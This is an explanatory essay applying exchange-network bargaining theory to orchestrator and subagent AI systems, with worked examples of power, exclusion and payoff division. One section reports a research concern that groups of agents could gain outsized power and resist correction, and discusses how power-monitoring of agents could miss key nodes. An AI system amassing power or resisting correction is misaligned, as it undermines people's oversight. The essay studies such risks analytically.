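# Network position and the concentration of power among orchestrator and subagent AI systems

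## Orchestrators, subagents and what power means in a network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. Many systems now run several agents at once. One of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces research on programs that share out work back to the 1980s. Language models have since made the arrangement common.

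Sociologists and economists have studied for decades how a person's position in a network, apart from talent or wealth, can get them better terms than others get. An orchestrator's position looks similar. Whether the older results apply to it depends on what the links in an AI system carry and on how power is defined.

### How an orchestrator system works

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give an example of four agents that together can produce a financial analysis of a company for a client, though none of them could do it alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C extracts the key figures from the filings, such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trend from the figures and the news. Agent A then writes the summary.

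The same job could run on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as it stood in late 2026. Its subagent manual, *Create custom subagents*, describes the steps. The client's request arrives in the main conversation, where agent A acts as orchestrator. A has a short description of each available subagent, picks agent B and writes it a message setting out the task. B receives that message, its own standing instructions and usually some project files, but neither A's conversation with the client nor the documents A has already read. (A special kind of subagent, a "fork", does get a copy of the whole conversation.) A definition file fixes B's tools, and can cap its number of turns or put it on a cheaper model. When B finishes, it returns a summary that leaves out the raw search results and dead ends. If B runs out of turns, A gets the partial output and can have B continue.

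Subagents in Claude Code can create their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, with up to 20 running at once. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was more restrictive as of May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it allowed six open threads and a single layer by default, and created subagents only when the user explicitly asked. The developer Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* that OpenAI has since begun testing a version that runs on OpenAI's servers, where a root model can create a tree of subagents. Other firms' coding tools also use subagents, and in March Willison (2026) listed seven tools that document the pattern. Developers can also train a dedicated orchestrator, as *E³-Orch* (2026) does with reinforcement learning.

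Splitting work among agents improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. On a benchmark of entry-level financial analysis, close to the example above, the orchestrator design raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8 percent. On Plancraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, it cut the score from 0.568 to 0.282. The reason is fairly clear from the logs. To craft a wall, the orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, though only the crafting needed a separate agent.

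These tests used models from 2025 and earlier. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45 percent, so the gain on financial work may well be smaller with current models. Extra agents also cost more to run, because providers charge by the token, or word fragment. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its 2025 research system, an early product of this kind, used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

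### Topologies, and why the drawing is not enough

The pattern of links among agents is the system's topology. Kim and colleagues give formal definitions of the star, the mesh and the hybrid, under the names centralized, decentralized and hybrid. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) adds the chain, and *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) the tree. Applied to the financial analysis, they look like this:

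| Topology | Links | The financial analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Each subagent has one link, to the orchestrator | B returns the filings to A, and A passes them to C |
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | B hands the filings to C, C hands the figures to D, and D finishes the report |
| Tree | The orchestrator directs managers, who direct workers; reports go back up the same way | A gives all the filings to C, and C creates one worker per filing |
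| Mesh | Every agent has a link to every other | All four exchange drafts over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | A star plus some links between subagents | A assigns the work, but D can ask C directly about a doubtful figure |

The direct links between subagents in the hybrid are called lateral links because they do not pass through the orchestrator. The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of agents. With one orchestrator and 20 subagents, a star has 20 links and a mesh has 210.

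A hub is a node to which most or all other nodes have links, whatever its official role. It doesn't necessarily have power over those nodes. In one of Kim and colleagues' designs, which they call independent, every agent sends its output to a central aggregator, which strings the outputs together without comparing them. The network is a star, but its hub has no discretion. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a router that matches each request to one of a fixed set of tasks and calls the worker for it. The router chooses who works but, unlike an orchestrator, can't invent a new division of labour.

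Kim and colleagues therefore specify the orchestrator's policy separately from the topology. The policy determines how the orchestrator combines the subagents' outputs, whether it can override them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. All four could change while the links between agents stayed the same.

### Four networks in one system

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines topology as "how agents are connected and how authority flows among them". That puts two things into one word, and they can diverge. An orchestrator system contains at least four networks, with the same agents in each but different links:

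- **Messages: who may write to whom.** In Claude Code this is a star by default. Subagents to which the orchestrator has given names can also write to one another, which makes it a hybrid.
- **Payment: who pays whom.** Inside Claude Code no agent pays another. Every subagent's requests count against the user's usage limits, and the orchestrator influences the total through the number of subagents it creates and the models it picks for them. Tomašev and colleagues have a different setting in mind, a market in which agents buy skills from other agents.
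- **Permissions: who may use which tools and data.** A subagent's definition can connect it to an outside service that the orchestrator cannot reach.
- **Access to the user: who can ask the user questions and deliver the answer.** Claude Code withholds the tool for questioning the user from every subagent. The traffic in the other direction is freer, since a user can open a running subagent's transcript and write to it.

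Suppose the client's firm has one login to a paid database of filings and gives it only to Agent B. B is marginal in the message network, where its single link is to A, but in the permission network it is the only route to the filings. A, the hub of everything else, has no access to them. The orchestrator's authority is also limited. According to Anthropic, a subagent follows directions from the agent that launched it, but only the user or the permission system can approve a blocked action. No agent's message counts as the user's approval or can change a subagent's permission settings.

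Small product changes alter the structure of some of these networks but not others. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode, off by default, in which a lead agent works with "teammates". The teammates can message each other, claim unassigned tasks from a shared list, and take instructions directly from the user. The lead is no longer the only channel between the teammates or between them and the user, though it still creates the team and combines the findings. Its title can also suggest more control than it has. When a teammate finishes a plan in read-only planning mode, it sends the lead an approval request, but the software approves the request on arrival, without the lead reviewing it.

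### Power as dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied the definition on which much of the later research on networks builds. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

power (A over B) = dependence (B on A)

power (B over A) = dependence (A on B)

By power Emerson meant a potential: the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Dependence rises with how much a party has invested in goals that the other controls, and falls with how easily that party can reach the same goals elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. In later terms, it depends on the outside option, the best a party can get without dealing with its present partner. Emerson left the exact formula open, as something to establish by observation. The two equations can give equal results at a high level or a low one, so balance doesn't mean the absence of power: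 two parties who badly need each other each have a great deal of it. The power advantage is the difference between the two sides. (Emerson also described operations that bring a lopsided relation back towards balance, and these bear on how one might redesign a system.)

If any search agent can do B's job and A can easily create another, A hardly depends on B. In the star version of *PANDA* (2026), a design for agent systems that survive crashes, for example, the orchestrator can replace an agent that repeatedly fails to give a reasonable answer. But if B holds the only login to the filings, A depends heavily on B. B's dependence on A varies just as much. If B exists only for one task, it gets its instructions, context and audience from A and has no other source for them. If B instead belongs to a separate firm and sells searches to forty orchestrators, losing A would do it little harm. The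 message network is the same star in all these cases, so its shape doesn't show how much A and B depend on each other.

Two parts of the definition, goals and resistance, are hard to apply to software. Emerson bases dependence on goals, and it isn't obvious that a subagent has any beyond the task in its instructions. For an agent that a firm sells as a service, one can substitute the firm's revenue, which can be measured. Emerson also pointed out that power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. If a subagent complies with everything, an observer has no resistance to measure, so the orchestrator's power over it may be total, or the concept of power may not apply. Which of these is right depends partly on whether AI agents hold out for better terms when they have the chance, which experiments can test.

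Even with dependence as the common root, "power" in an agent system can refer to three different advantages:

- **A better share of a gain.** Suppose the client pays $100 for the analysis, separate firms own A and B, and the two must agree how to divide the money. They are then part of what sociologists call an exchange network, a set of parties in which only linked pairs can agree to divide a gain. Most of the mathematical results concern this kind of power. They have no direct application inside Claude Code, where there is no payment between agents to divide.
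- **Control of information.** Agent A decides what C learns about the request and which of D's findings the client reads. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an account by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks of work with Claude Code, describes the orchestrator as the only part of the system that accumulates understanding over a long session, while the subagents are disposable by design. In one later session Garg found that subagents did not follow the guidance loaded in the main session unless the orchestrator passed it on. This is one engineer's experience, but it fits the way the product starts a subagent with a fresh context.
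- **Authority to act.** An agent may be able to spend money, change files or create further agents. Emerson treated authority among people as legitimized power, vested in a role. In software it is more literal, because a permission system can block the action outright.

An orchestrator in a coding tool typically has a lot of control over information and some authority to act, but no share of any gain. A specialist agent in a market might earn most of the money on a job while having no information about what the job is for. So evidence about whether a system has one of these advantages is weak evidence about whether it has the others.

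### Why researchers worry about powerful orchestrators

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform all the tasks people routinely perform) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that delegate to each other. They think a better orchestrator could bring this about suddenly. They worry that checks on individual models might not catch it, since no single agent would have the dangerous capability.

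In such a patchwork, a group of agents that gained too much power could outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction. Whoever owns the best orchestration infrastructure could also pull further ahead economically. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to prevent any single agent, orchestrator, owner of agents or collective from amassing outsized power and computing capacity. They propose continuously monitoring transactions, dependencies and information flows to identify critical nodes and concentrations of power. To identify powerful agents, they suggest building on techniques for finding power in social networks, citing Fombrun (1983).

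The proposal concerns a future network much larger than present systems, and it includes no test of whether those techniques work on AI agents. Emerson would have objected to its simplest version, a monitor that gives each agent a single power score. The 1962 paper opens by criticizing community studies that ask who holds power and then rank people. Power, Emerson wrote, "is a property of the social relation", and calling someone powerful is empty until one specifies over whom. The monitor would repeat the mistake by rating Agent A highly for its many message links, and it could miss Agent B, which has the only login. Tomašev and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, adding that any measure of social influence would have to account for each agent's abilities, resources and tools.

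## Exclusion: why the most central position is not always the strongest

Techniques for finding power in social networks usually start from centrality, counting a position as strong if it has many links or short paths to everyone else. *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi, 1983) reported an experiment that showed how this can fail. Its design became the standard for later laboratory work, according to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the field by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016).

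### The standard experiment

Each participant occupies a position in an exchange network. Each linked pair has a pool of points to divide, often 24. The two exchange offers until they agree or time runs out, and without an agreement, neither gets anything from that pool.

The network matters because deals are limited. In most of these experiments, each person can close only one deal per round, so someone whose partners have all dealt with other people ends the round with nothing. This is called exclusion, and the fear of it changes the terms people agree to.

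Cook and colleagues put students into a network with five positions. One person, D, sat in the centre with links to two people in position E, and each E had a link to one outer person, F. These links were worth 24 points. Other links, worth 8 points, gave the outer positions an alternative. *Power and Centrality in Social Exchange* (Park and Vasilescu, 2023) reports that 100 students took part over 27 rounds, and that they knew only their own links and never saw other people's deals. Neuhofer and colleagues say this secrecy was meant to limit the effect of people's preference for equal outcomes.

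D ranks first on all the conventional measures of centrality, but E earned the most. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports that E took an average of 13.97 of the 24 points in deals with D and 15.43 in deals with F. That left D with about 10 points per deal and F with about 8.6.

E's advantage is real but modest. In theory, E could have taken up to 20 points, since F could get about 4 by falling back on a low-value link. The students in E's position got far less than that, and their advantage was clear only in the last nine rounds. In Cook and colleagues' simulations, E took about 17 to 18 points in the same network, and 19 to 20 in a larger one with 13 positions.

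### Why the centre of the line is weak

Without the cheap links, the network is a line:

F – E – D – E – F

With one slot each, at most two pairs can deal in a round, so at least one person always misses out. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, list the three ways a round can go:

- Each E deals with its own F, and D gets nothing.
- The left-hand E deals with its F, the right-hand E deals with D, and the right-hand F gets nothing.
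- The same thing happens in mirror image, and the left-hand F gets nothing.

Both Es always find a partner, but D sometimes doesn't, and may miss out more often than anyone else. Expected value theory, one theory that Borch and Girard cite, predicts that D finds a partner in 58 percent of rounds and each F in 71 percent. D has as many links as each E, but both of D's links lead to an E who could deal instead with an F who has no other possible partner. To get a deal, D has to offer about as much as that F would.

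Borch and Girard also report how people bargained in this line. When an E made the first deal of the round, it took 17.5 of the 24 points on average. The terms changed as people made deals and dropped out. If D had already dealt with one E, the other E and its F had only each other, and that E's share fell to 13.9. If one E had dealt with its F, the other E still had both D and an F competing for it, and took 18.8. So E's power depends partly on which deals close first, which a drawing of the network doesn't show.

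### Two ways to score a position

Markovsky, Willer and Patton proposed a simple index in 1988. Start at a position and count the paths that lead away from it, using only paths that don't overlap. Add the number of paths with an odd number of links and subtract the number with an even number. Centrality Zoo's *Graph theoretic power index* gives the formula as

index of i = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ − m₄ + …

where m₁ is the number of non-overlapping paths of length one from position i, m₂ the number of length two, and so on. A path of length one is a possible partner, which is good. A path of length two leads to a partner's other partner, who is a rival. A path of length three leads to someone who may take the rival off the market.

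In the line, E has two paths of length one, one of length two and one of length three, so its index is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. D has two of length one and two of length two, which gives 0. F has one path of each length from one to four, which also gives 0. The index therefore ranks both E's highest and D equal to the people at the ends.

Bonacich's measure is more general. Each position's score depends on the scores of its partners:

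c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

Here R is a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and the final 1 is a column of ones. Under this formula, a position gets α points for each partner, plus β times that partner's score. α only sets the scale.

Take α = 1 and β = −0.5. The rule then gives three equations for the line:

F = 1 − 0.5E

D = 2 − E

E = 2 − 0.5D − 0.5F

The solution is E = 2, D = 0 and F = 0. With β = +0.5 the minus signs become plus signs, and the solution is D = 16, E = 14 and F = 8.

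| Position | Links | Path index | Bonacich, β = −0.5 | Bonacich, β = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (centre) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| E (between) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| F (end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The sign of β represents how one deal affects another. It is negative when a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, as in the experiment. A partner with many options is then a disadvantage, because that partner can deal with someone else. β is positive when one exchange depends on or feeds another. In a communication network, for example, people can pass on only what they have received, so well-informed contacts are an advantage. The size of β determines how much distant positions affect the score. When β is zero, the score depends only on the number of links.

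A mildly negative β fits the 1983 results best. At −0.5 the measure gives D and F the same score, although D did a little better than F in the experiment. At −0.4 it ranks D between E and F, which is the order Cook and colleagues found.

Both scores have failed in some cases. Another of the 1983 networks has seven positions, with D in the centre, three E's around it, and one F attached to each E. Bonacich's measure ranks D first whatever the value of β, but E earned the most in the simulations. Bonacich got the right order only after an admittedly ad hoc change that let each F add to its E's score but not the reverse. The path index handles this network correctly, giving 2 to E and 0 to D and F. But according to a grant summary on Grantome, a problem was later found in how that index sorts networks into strong and weak power, and the investigators developed two other methods. A system for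 monitoring AI agents would make the same errors if it relied on either score alone.

### The line as a team of agents

The line is also a small tree of agents. D is the top orchestrator, the two E's are middle managers, and each F is a worker with a single manager. Suppose that five separate firms own them, that any linked pair can complete a job worth $24, and that each agent can do only one job at a time. The managers then have the advantage, and D has the same score as the workers. D can threaten to take its job to the other manager, but that manager can also work with its own worker instead.

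This reading assumes that the manager works with either D or F, but not both. In ordinary delegation, however, D gives a manager a task and the manager passes part of it to F, so the second exchange depends on the first. That calls for a positive β, which gives D the highest score, 16.

Bonacich works through a similar case, a chain of command in which A directs B, and B directs C and D. β is the probability that an agent who receives an order passes it on. If α is 1, B scores 2, one for each subordinate. A scores 1 + 2β, which is 1 for B plus 2β for the orders that B relays to C and D. So A scores higher than B only if B passes on more than half of A's orders.

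Agents' ranking in the network of instructions can therefore be the reverse of their ranking in the network of payments. An orchestrator might direct everything its managers do and still get poor terms from them if their firms can sell the same hours to someone else.

### Strong, weak and equal power

How much exclusion is worth varies a great deal between networks. Sociologists in the tradition called network exchange theory divide exchange networks into three classes. Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, gives the definitions:

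- **Strong power.** There are exactly two kinds of position. High-power positions never miss out. Low-power positions have links only to high-power ones, and at least one of them must miss out each round.
- **Equal power.** Every position has the same chance of finding a partner.
- **Weak power.** Everything else.

The simplest strong-power network is a line of three people in which the middle person, the hub, can make a deal with only one of the other two. Each partner knows the other will take the deal, so they undercut each other until the hub has nearly everything. In earlier research that Borch and Girard cite, the hub's share is about 23 of 24 points. The five-person line also meets the definition of strong power, but Borch and Girard call it "semi-strong" because the E's usually end up with only about three quarters of the pool.

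Weak power is milder. In a line of four, B – A – A – B, where each position can make one deal, both B's miss out if the A's choose each other. If each A picks a partner at random, this happens a quarter of the time, so each B has a 75 percent chance of a deal and each A is certain of one.

Network exchange theory turns these chances into shares through an idea called resistance. Each side weighs how far an offer falls short of its best hope against how much better the offer is than no deal:

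resistance = (best hope − offer) / (offer − result without a deal)

The two sides settle where their resistances are equal. In the version that Emanuelson tested, a side with a better chance of finding a partner can hope for more at best and also expects more without a deal. In the line of four, B can hope for 21 points at best and expects 9 without a deal, while A can hope for 24 and expects 12. Their resistances are equal when A gets 13.5 points and B gets 10.5. Borch and Girard found that A got 14.1 in first deals.

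Emanuelson used the same data to check whether extra links alone raise a position's earnings. The comparison covered two advantaged positions in each of three networks, both certain of a deal but one with more links. All six positions averaged between 12.7 and 14.5 points, and the better-connected position earned significantly more in only one network. Extra links seem to help mainly by making exclusion less likely, so a position that is already safe gains little from more of them.

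Most of these networks are tiny, but *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) tested networks of 36 people, who bargained simultaneously over $2 per link and had only 60 seconds to close their deals. In the networks where each person had one slot, a person's share rose with the number of their own links (a correlation of 0.59) and fell with the average number of links their partners had (−0.60). The study also compared two groups of people whose own links and partners' links looked identical on screen. The groups differed only in who their rivals were, meaning their partners' other partners. The average share was 35 percent when the rivals had no other options and 57 percent when they had many. Competition that people could not see therefore affected their shares, in the alternating pattern that the path index predicts.

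A standard game-theoretic model predicted at least 30 deals in which one side took about 98 percent, but only six deals were that lopsided. A third of all deals in the main session were exactly even. Most people evidently won't give up almost everything, even when their alternative is nothing. These results don't show whether software would also refuse such deals.

### When the hub needs everyone

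So far any one partner would do. A film director who has to cast three particular actors is in a different position, and Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, uses this case to show how a hub can be weak. The classification rests on three numbers: N is how many partners a party has, M is how many deals it can profit from in a round (its slots), and Q is the smallest number of deals it needs to get any benefit at all. For an orchestrator linked to three separately owned subagents, N is 3, and the possibilities are:

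| Connection | M | Q | The orchestrator's situation | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 1 | 1 | It can use one subagent, and any will do | The orchestrator |
| Null | 3 | 1 | It can use all three, and each job pays by itself | Nobody |
| Inclusive | 3 | 3 | The job fails unless all three take part | The subagents |
| Inclusive with a spare | 3 | 2 | It would like all three but can manage with two | Nobody |
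| Inclusive and exclusive | 2 | 2 | It needs two, and the third gets nothing | The orchestrator |

All five rows describe a star with the same links.

Inclusive connection weakens the hub because each deal gives it more to lose in the next. The director and the first actor negotiate on even terms, since each would lose only that deal if they failed to agree. If talks with the second actor failed, the director would also lose the gain from the first deal, while the second actor would lose only the present one. By the third actor, the director has two earlier gains at risk. If each deal divides 24 points, the resistance formula gives the director 12 points from the first, 9.6 from the second and about 8.3 from the third. Patton and Willer (1990) first identified this kind of connection in *Connection and Power in Centralized Exchange Networks*, and their experiments supported the predictions.

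The director avoids this problem by having one spare actor. If the director wants three actors but can make the film with two, no single actor can hold up the project, and the director and each actor split their deal evenly. If the director can hire only two of the three, the actors compete and the director gets nearly everything.

The financial analysis from the previous section looks inclusive. Agent A needs filings from B, figures from C and a calculation from D, and the client won't pay for the report if any of these is missing. A single spare agent would not be enough, because B, C and D do different work. A second agent that can run code doesn't help if B holds the only login to the filings. A would need a substitute for every agent that might hold out.

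The work also has a fixed order, since C has nothing to extract until B delivers. Emanuelson treats a fixed order of deals as a variant of inclusion. The hub is then weakest in its first deal, because everything it hopes to earn later depends on that one. The party who controls the first step can charge a fee for letting the rest go ahead. An experiment in *Inclusion and ordering* combined the two conditions, and the effects were stronger than the theory had predicted. This suggests that B could get better terms at the start of the job than you would expect from its single link.

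The case where nobody is excluded is perhaps the most relevant to orchestrators that run many subagents at once. A hub with 20 partners and 20 slots can deal with all of them, so they have no reason to undercut each other. Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support this. In an earlier session, where everyone could deal with all their partners, 82 percent of deals were even, compared with 33 percent in the main session, which limited the number of deals. In one network where everyone had four links, people with one slot got a 57 percent share in their deals with people who had three slots. Extra slots lower a party's share of each deal, though its total can still be higher because it closes more deals.

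Emanuelson attributes control at the top of a hierarchy to competition among subordinates, not to the hierarchy itself. Subordinates competing for a few promotions each try to be the most obedient, but the pressure to obey weakens when promotion goes by favouritism. A subagent that ends with its task has no promotion to compete for, but a firm that rents out agents competes for something similar if it wants to stay on an orchestrator's list of preferred suppliers.

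### How common strong power is

Researchers chose networks where they expected to see an effect, so their examples overstate how often position matters a great deal. Van Assen (2003), in *Exchange Networks*, measured this bias by classifying a population of 142,660 networks with up to nine members and one slot per member. Only 4 percent had strong power, compared with 43 percent of the 51 networks that earlier studies had examined. The result hardly depends on the theory used to classify the networks, since the two that van Assen applied disagreed about only 301 of them.

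The census counts every possible network equally, and most possible networks have far more links than engineers normally build. Designers favour shapes such as trees, but there are only 47 different trees with nine nodes, so these shapes hardly affect the total. The 4 percent figure therefore should not be read as the chance that an agent system has strong power.

In *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010), van Assen used network exchange theory to derive two warning signs of strong power: members with only one possible partner, and an absence of triangles, meaning that a member's partners are not linked to each other. In simulations of networks with up to 144 members, density (the share of possible links that exist) mattered most. Dense networks had no strong power, except where buyers could deal only with sellers. Strong power was common in sparse networks, and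 its frequency depended on the network's overall shape and the two warning signs.

A star of subagents has both signs, since each subagent is linked only to the orchestrator. It is also about as sparse as a connected network can be. If more subagents are willing to do the job than the orchestrator has slots for, and it needs only enough to fill those slots, the theory predicts strong power.

A single lateral link can change this. If a hub with one slot has three partners, and two of them can also deal with each other, those two have an alternative to the hub. In Emanuelson's 2005 data, where this network is named "Stem", the hub took only 14 to 15 of 24 points from the partner linked only to it. That is much closer to an even split than the 23 or so that the middle person gets in a line of three.

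The effects of adding other links are harder to predict. *Dynamic exchange networks* tested several plausible rules about how adding or deleting a link changes the payoffs of the two people it joins, their neighbours, and the network as a whole. Under expected value theory, each rule failed in at least one of the 13,597 networks with up to eight members. Anyone who wants to know how a particular link would change an orchestrator's share has to calculate it for that network.

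## Calculating how a gain is divided

The calculation starts with two parties and no network around them. Suppose a client will pay v for a job that an orchestrator and a subagent from separate firms can only do together. If talks fail, the orchestrator can get d₁ elsewhere and the subagent can get d₂. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule under which each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, the amount by which the deal beats the two outside options combined:

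x₁ = d₁ + ½(v − d₁ − d₂)

x₂ = d₂ + ½(v − d₁ − d₂)

If the job pays $100, and the orchestrator could earn $40 elsewhere and the subagent nothing, the surplus is $60. Each gets half the surplus on top of what it could earn elsewhere, so the orchestrator gets $70 and the subagent $30. Each extra dollar that one of them could earn elsewhere raises its payment by 50 cents. Rong and Tang (2026) note in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* that when only money is at stake, this is the everyday rule of splitting the difference, and they cite Aristotle for an early discussion of it.

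In a network, a party's outside option, meaning what it can get elsewhere, depends on the deals other parties are making. Those deals depend on outside options too, so you have to solve for all the deals and outside options together.

### Stable and balanced outcomes

An outcome specifies who deals with whom and what everyone gets. For now each party has one slot. The two sides of a deal share its value, and a party without a deal gets 0. Write v_ij for the value of a deal between i and j, and x_i for what i gets. The outcome is stable if

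x_i + x_j ≥ v_ij

for every linked pair that isn't dealing. If the sum were any smaller, i and j could drop their present partners, deal with each other and both come out ahead.

Stability often leaves a lot open. Take a line of four agents in which every deal is worth 1:

outer – inner – inner – outer

Each outer agent deals with the inner agent next to it. Stability then requires only that the two inner agents get at least 1 between them. Each inner agent could take the whole gain from its own deal, or one could do so while the other gets nothing.

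Balance narrows this down by applying Nash's rule to every deal. A party's outside option is the most it could keep after luring away another neighbour, k, who has to end up no worse off than now:

d_i = the largest value of v_ik − x_k over i's other neighbours k, or 0 if none is positive

A balanced outcome is a stable one in which x_i − d_i = x_j − d_j for every pair that deals. Rochford introduced the idea in economics in 1984, and the sociologists Cook and Yamagishi arrived at it independently in 1992.

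In the line of four, let the left inner agent get x and the right inner agent y. The outer agents have nobody else to deal with, so their outside options are 0. The left inner agent could lure the right one away by paying it y, which would leave 1 − y. Nash's rule gives

x = (1 − y) + ½(1 − (1 − y)) = 1 − y/2

and in the same way y = 1 − x/2. The only solution is x = y = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for each outer agent. The inner agents never deal with each other, but the link between them is the reason they get twice as much as the outer ones.

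### Spare subagents

An orchestrator usually has more than one slot. *Network bargaining with general capacities* (Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann, 2013) extends both definitions to that case. The orchestrator's outside option in a deal is the most it could get by offering the slot to an agent it isn't already using. Each deal has to give it at least that much, and the two sides split the surplus equally.

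Suppose each subagent in a star network has one slot and is linked only to the orchestrator, and each deal is worth 1. If the orchestrator has one slot and three subagents, two of the subagents are idle and would work for almost nothing. The orchestrator's outside option is therefore 1, so it takes the whole gain. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the same result from prices, with one seller and two buyers. Both buyers want the good at any price below 1, so the price rises to 1 and the seller gets the whole gain.

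With three slots, the orchestrator uses all three subagents. It has no replacements for them and they have no other customer, so all the outside options are 0 and each deal splits the gain evenly. With two slots, one subagent is idle again. It could replace either of the other two, so the orchestrator's outside option is 1 in both deals.

| Slots | Subagents | Orchestrator's share of each deal | Orchestrator's total | Subagents' total |
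|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A single spare subagent is enough to give the orchestrator the whole gain, so it can have a reason to leave work undone. With three subagents, it earns 3/2 by using all of them and 2 by using only two, even though the total gain falls from 3 to 2. This works only if the subagents believe that it won't open a third slot. Keeping a fourth subagent on call would also be worth up to 3/2 to the orchestrator, even if that subagent never did any work.

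Now suppose there are two orchestrators, each linked to all three subagents. If each orchestrator has one slot, one subagent is always idle, and the orchestrators take everything. If the links stay the same but each orchestrator has two slots, there are four slots for three subagents, so one slot is always empty. The orchestrator with the empty slot would give up almost 1 to fill it, so every subagent can demand that much, and the subagents take everything.

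With three slots in total, the theory doesn't predict a single split. Any split is balanced if it is the same in all three deals, even one that gives one side everything.

### When the job needs everyone

So far each deal has produced its own gain. In the financial analysis, the client pays once, for the complete report. No pair can earn anything by itself, so a rule that divides gains pair by pair doesn't apply. Requiring stability doesn't determine the division either, because every division of the payment is stable when no smaller group could earn anything by leaving.

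A common tool for such cases is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the amount that its arrival adds to what the group can earn. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

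Here n is the number of parties, v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S joined before i.

The orchestrator and its three subagents can arrive in 24 orders. Whoever arrives last completes the team and is credited with the report's full value, set here at 1. Each party arrives last in six of the orders, so each gets 1/4. The orchestrator gets nothing extra for having three links. If it instead did a separate job with each subagent, and each job produced its own gain, it would get half the total. In Emanuelson's model of a film director who needs three particular actors, the director gets about 42 percent.

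Suppose a second agent can do B's work. B now adds something only if it arrives after A, C and D but before the second agent, which happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders. B and the second agent each get 1/20 of the gain, and A, C and D each get 3/10. So having a substitute for one specialist benefits the orchestrator no more than it benefits the other specialists.

If each of the three specialists has a double, the orchestrator's Shapley value rises to 16/35 of the gain, or 46 percent. The stability rule would then give the orchestrator the whole gain, since it could drop any one subagent without reducing the gain. The two rules disagree because the Shapley average includes orders of arrival in which the doubles haven't joined yet. The Shapley value is probably better read as a measure of what each party contributes than as a forecast of what competing parties would accept.

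### Adding lateral links

Go back to one slot each, with every linked pair able to complete a deal worth 1. An orchestrator with three subagents takes 1. Now link two of the subagents, S2 and S3, to each other. Two deals are possible at once: S2 with S3, and the orchestrator with S1. S2 and S3 are in identical positions, so they get 1/2 each. The orchestrator could lure either of them away for 1/2 and keep the other half, while S1 has no alternative. Nash's rule gives the orchestrator

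1/2 + ½(1 − 1/2) = 3/4

Its share falls from 1 to 3/4. S1 has no new link, but its share rises from 0 to 1/4 because two of its rivals now have another option.

With a fourth subagent, the orchestrator takes 1 again despite the same link. S2 and S3 deal with each other, but S1 and S4 still compete for the orchestrator's only slot.

If you link S1 and S4 as well, the network has no stable outcome, so the theory doesn't predict who gets what. There are five agents and at most two deals, so at least one agent gets 0. If it is the orchestrator, then at least one subagent in each pair gets 1/2 or less and would gain by switching to the orchestrator, which would accept almost nothing. If it is S1, because S4 is dealing with the orchestrator, then S1 would accept almost nothing from either of them. S4 and the orchestrator would each have to be getting 1 to have no reason to switch, but they have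 only 1 to share. The same argument applies whichever subagent is left out.

### When a solution exists, and how to compute it

Kleinberg and Tardos proved in *Balanced outcomes in social exchange networks* (2008) that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one. Kanoria, Bayati and colleagues summarize the linear programming test for this in *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009). The test compares the largest total gain from whole deals with the largest total when half deals are also allowed. A half deal takes half a slot from each side and produces half the gain. A stable outcome exists if and only if allowing half deals can't raise the total.

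The network with two lateral links fails the test. Whole deals produce at most 2. If half deals are allowed, S2 and S3 still make one whole deal, and the orchestrator, S1 and S4 make three half deals among themselves, for a total of 2.5. This rules out a stable outcome. In a stable outcome, every linked pair together gets at least the value of a deal between them, so the payoffs add up to at least the value of any plan of half deals, which here is 2.5. Whole deals produce only 2, so some pair must be getting too little.

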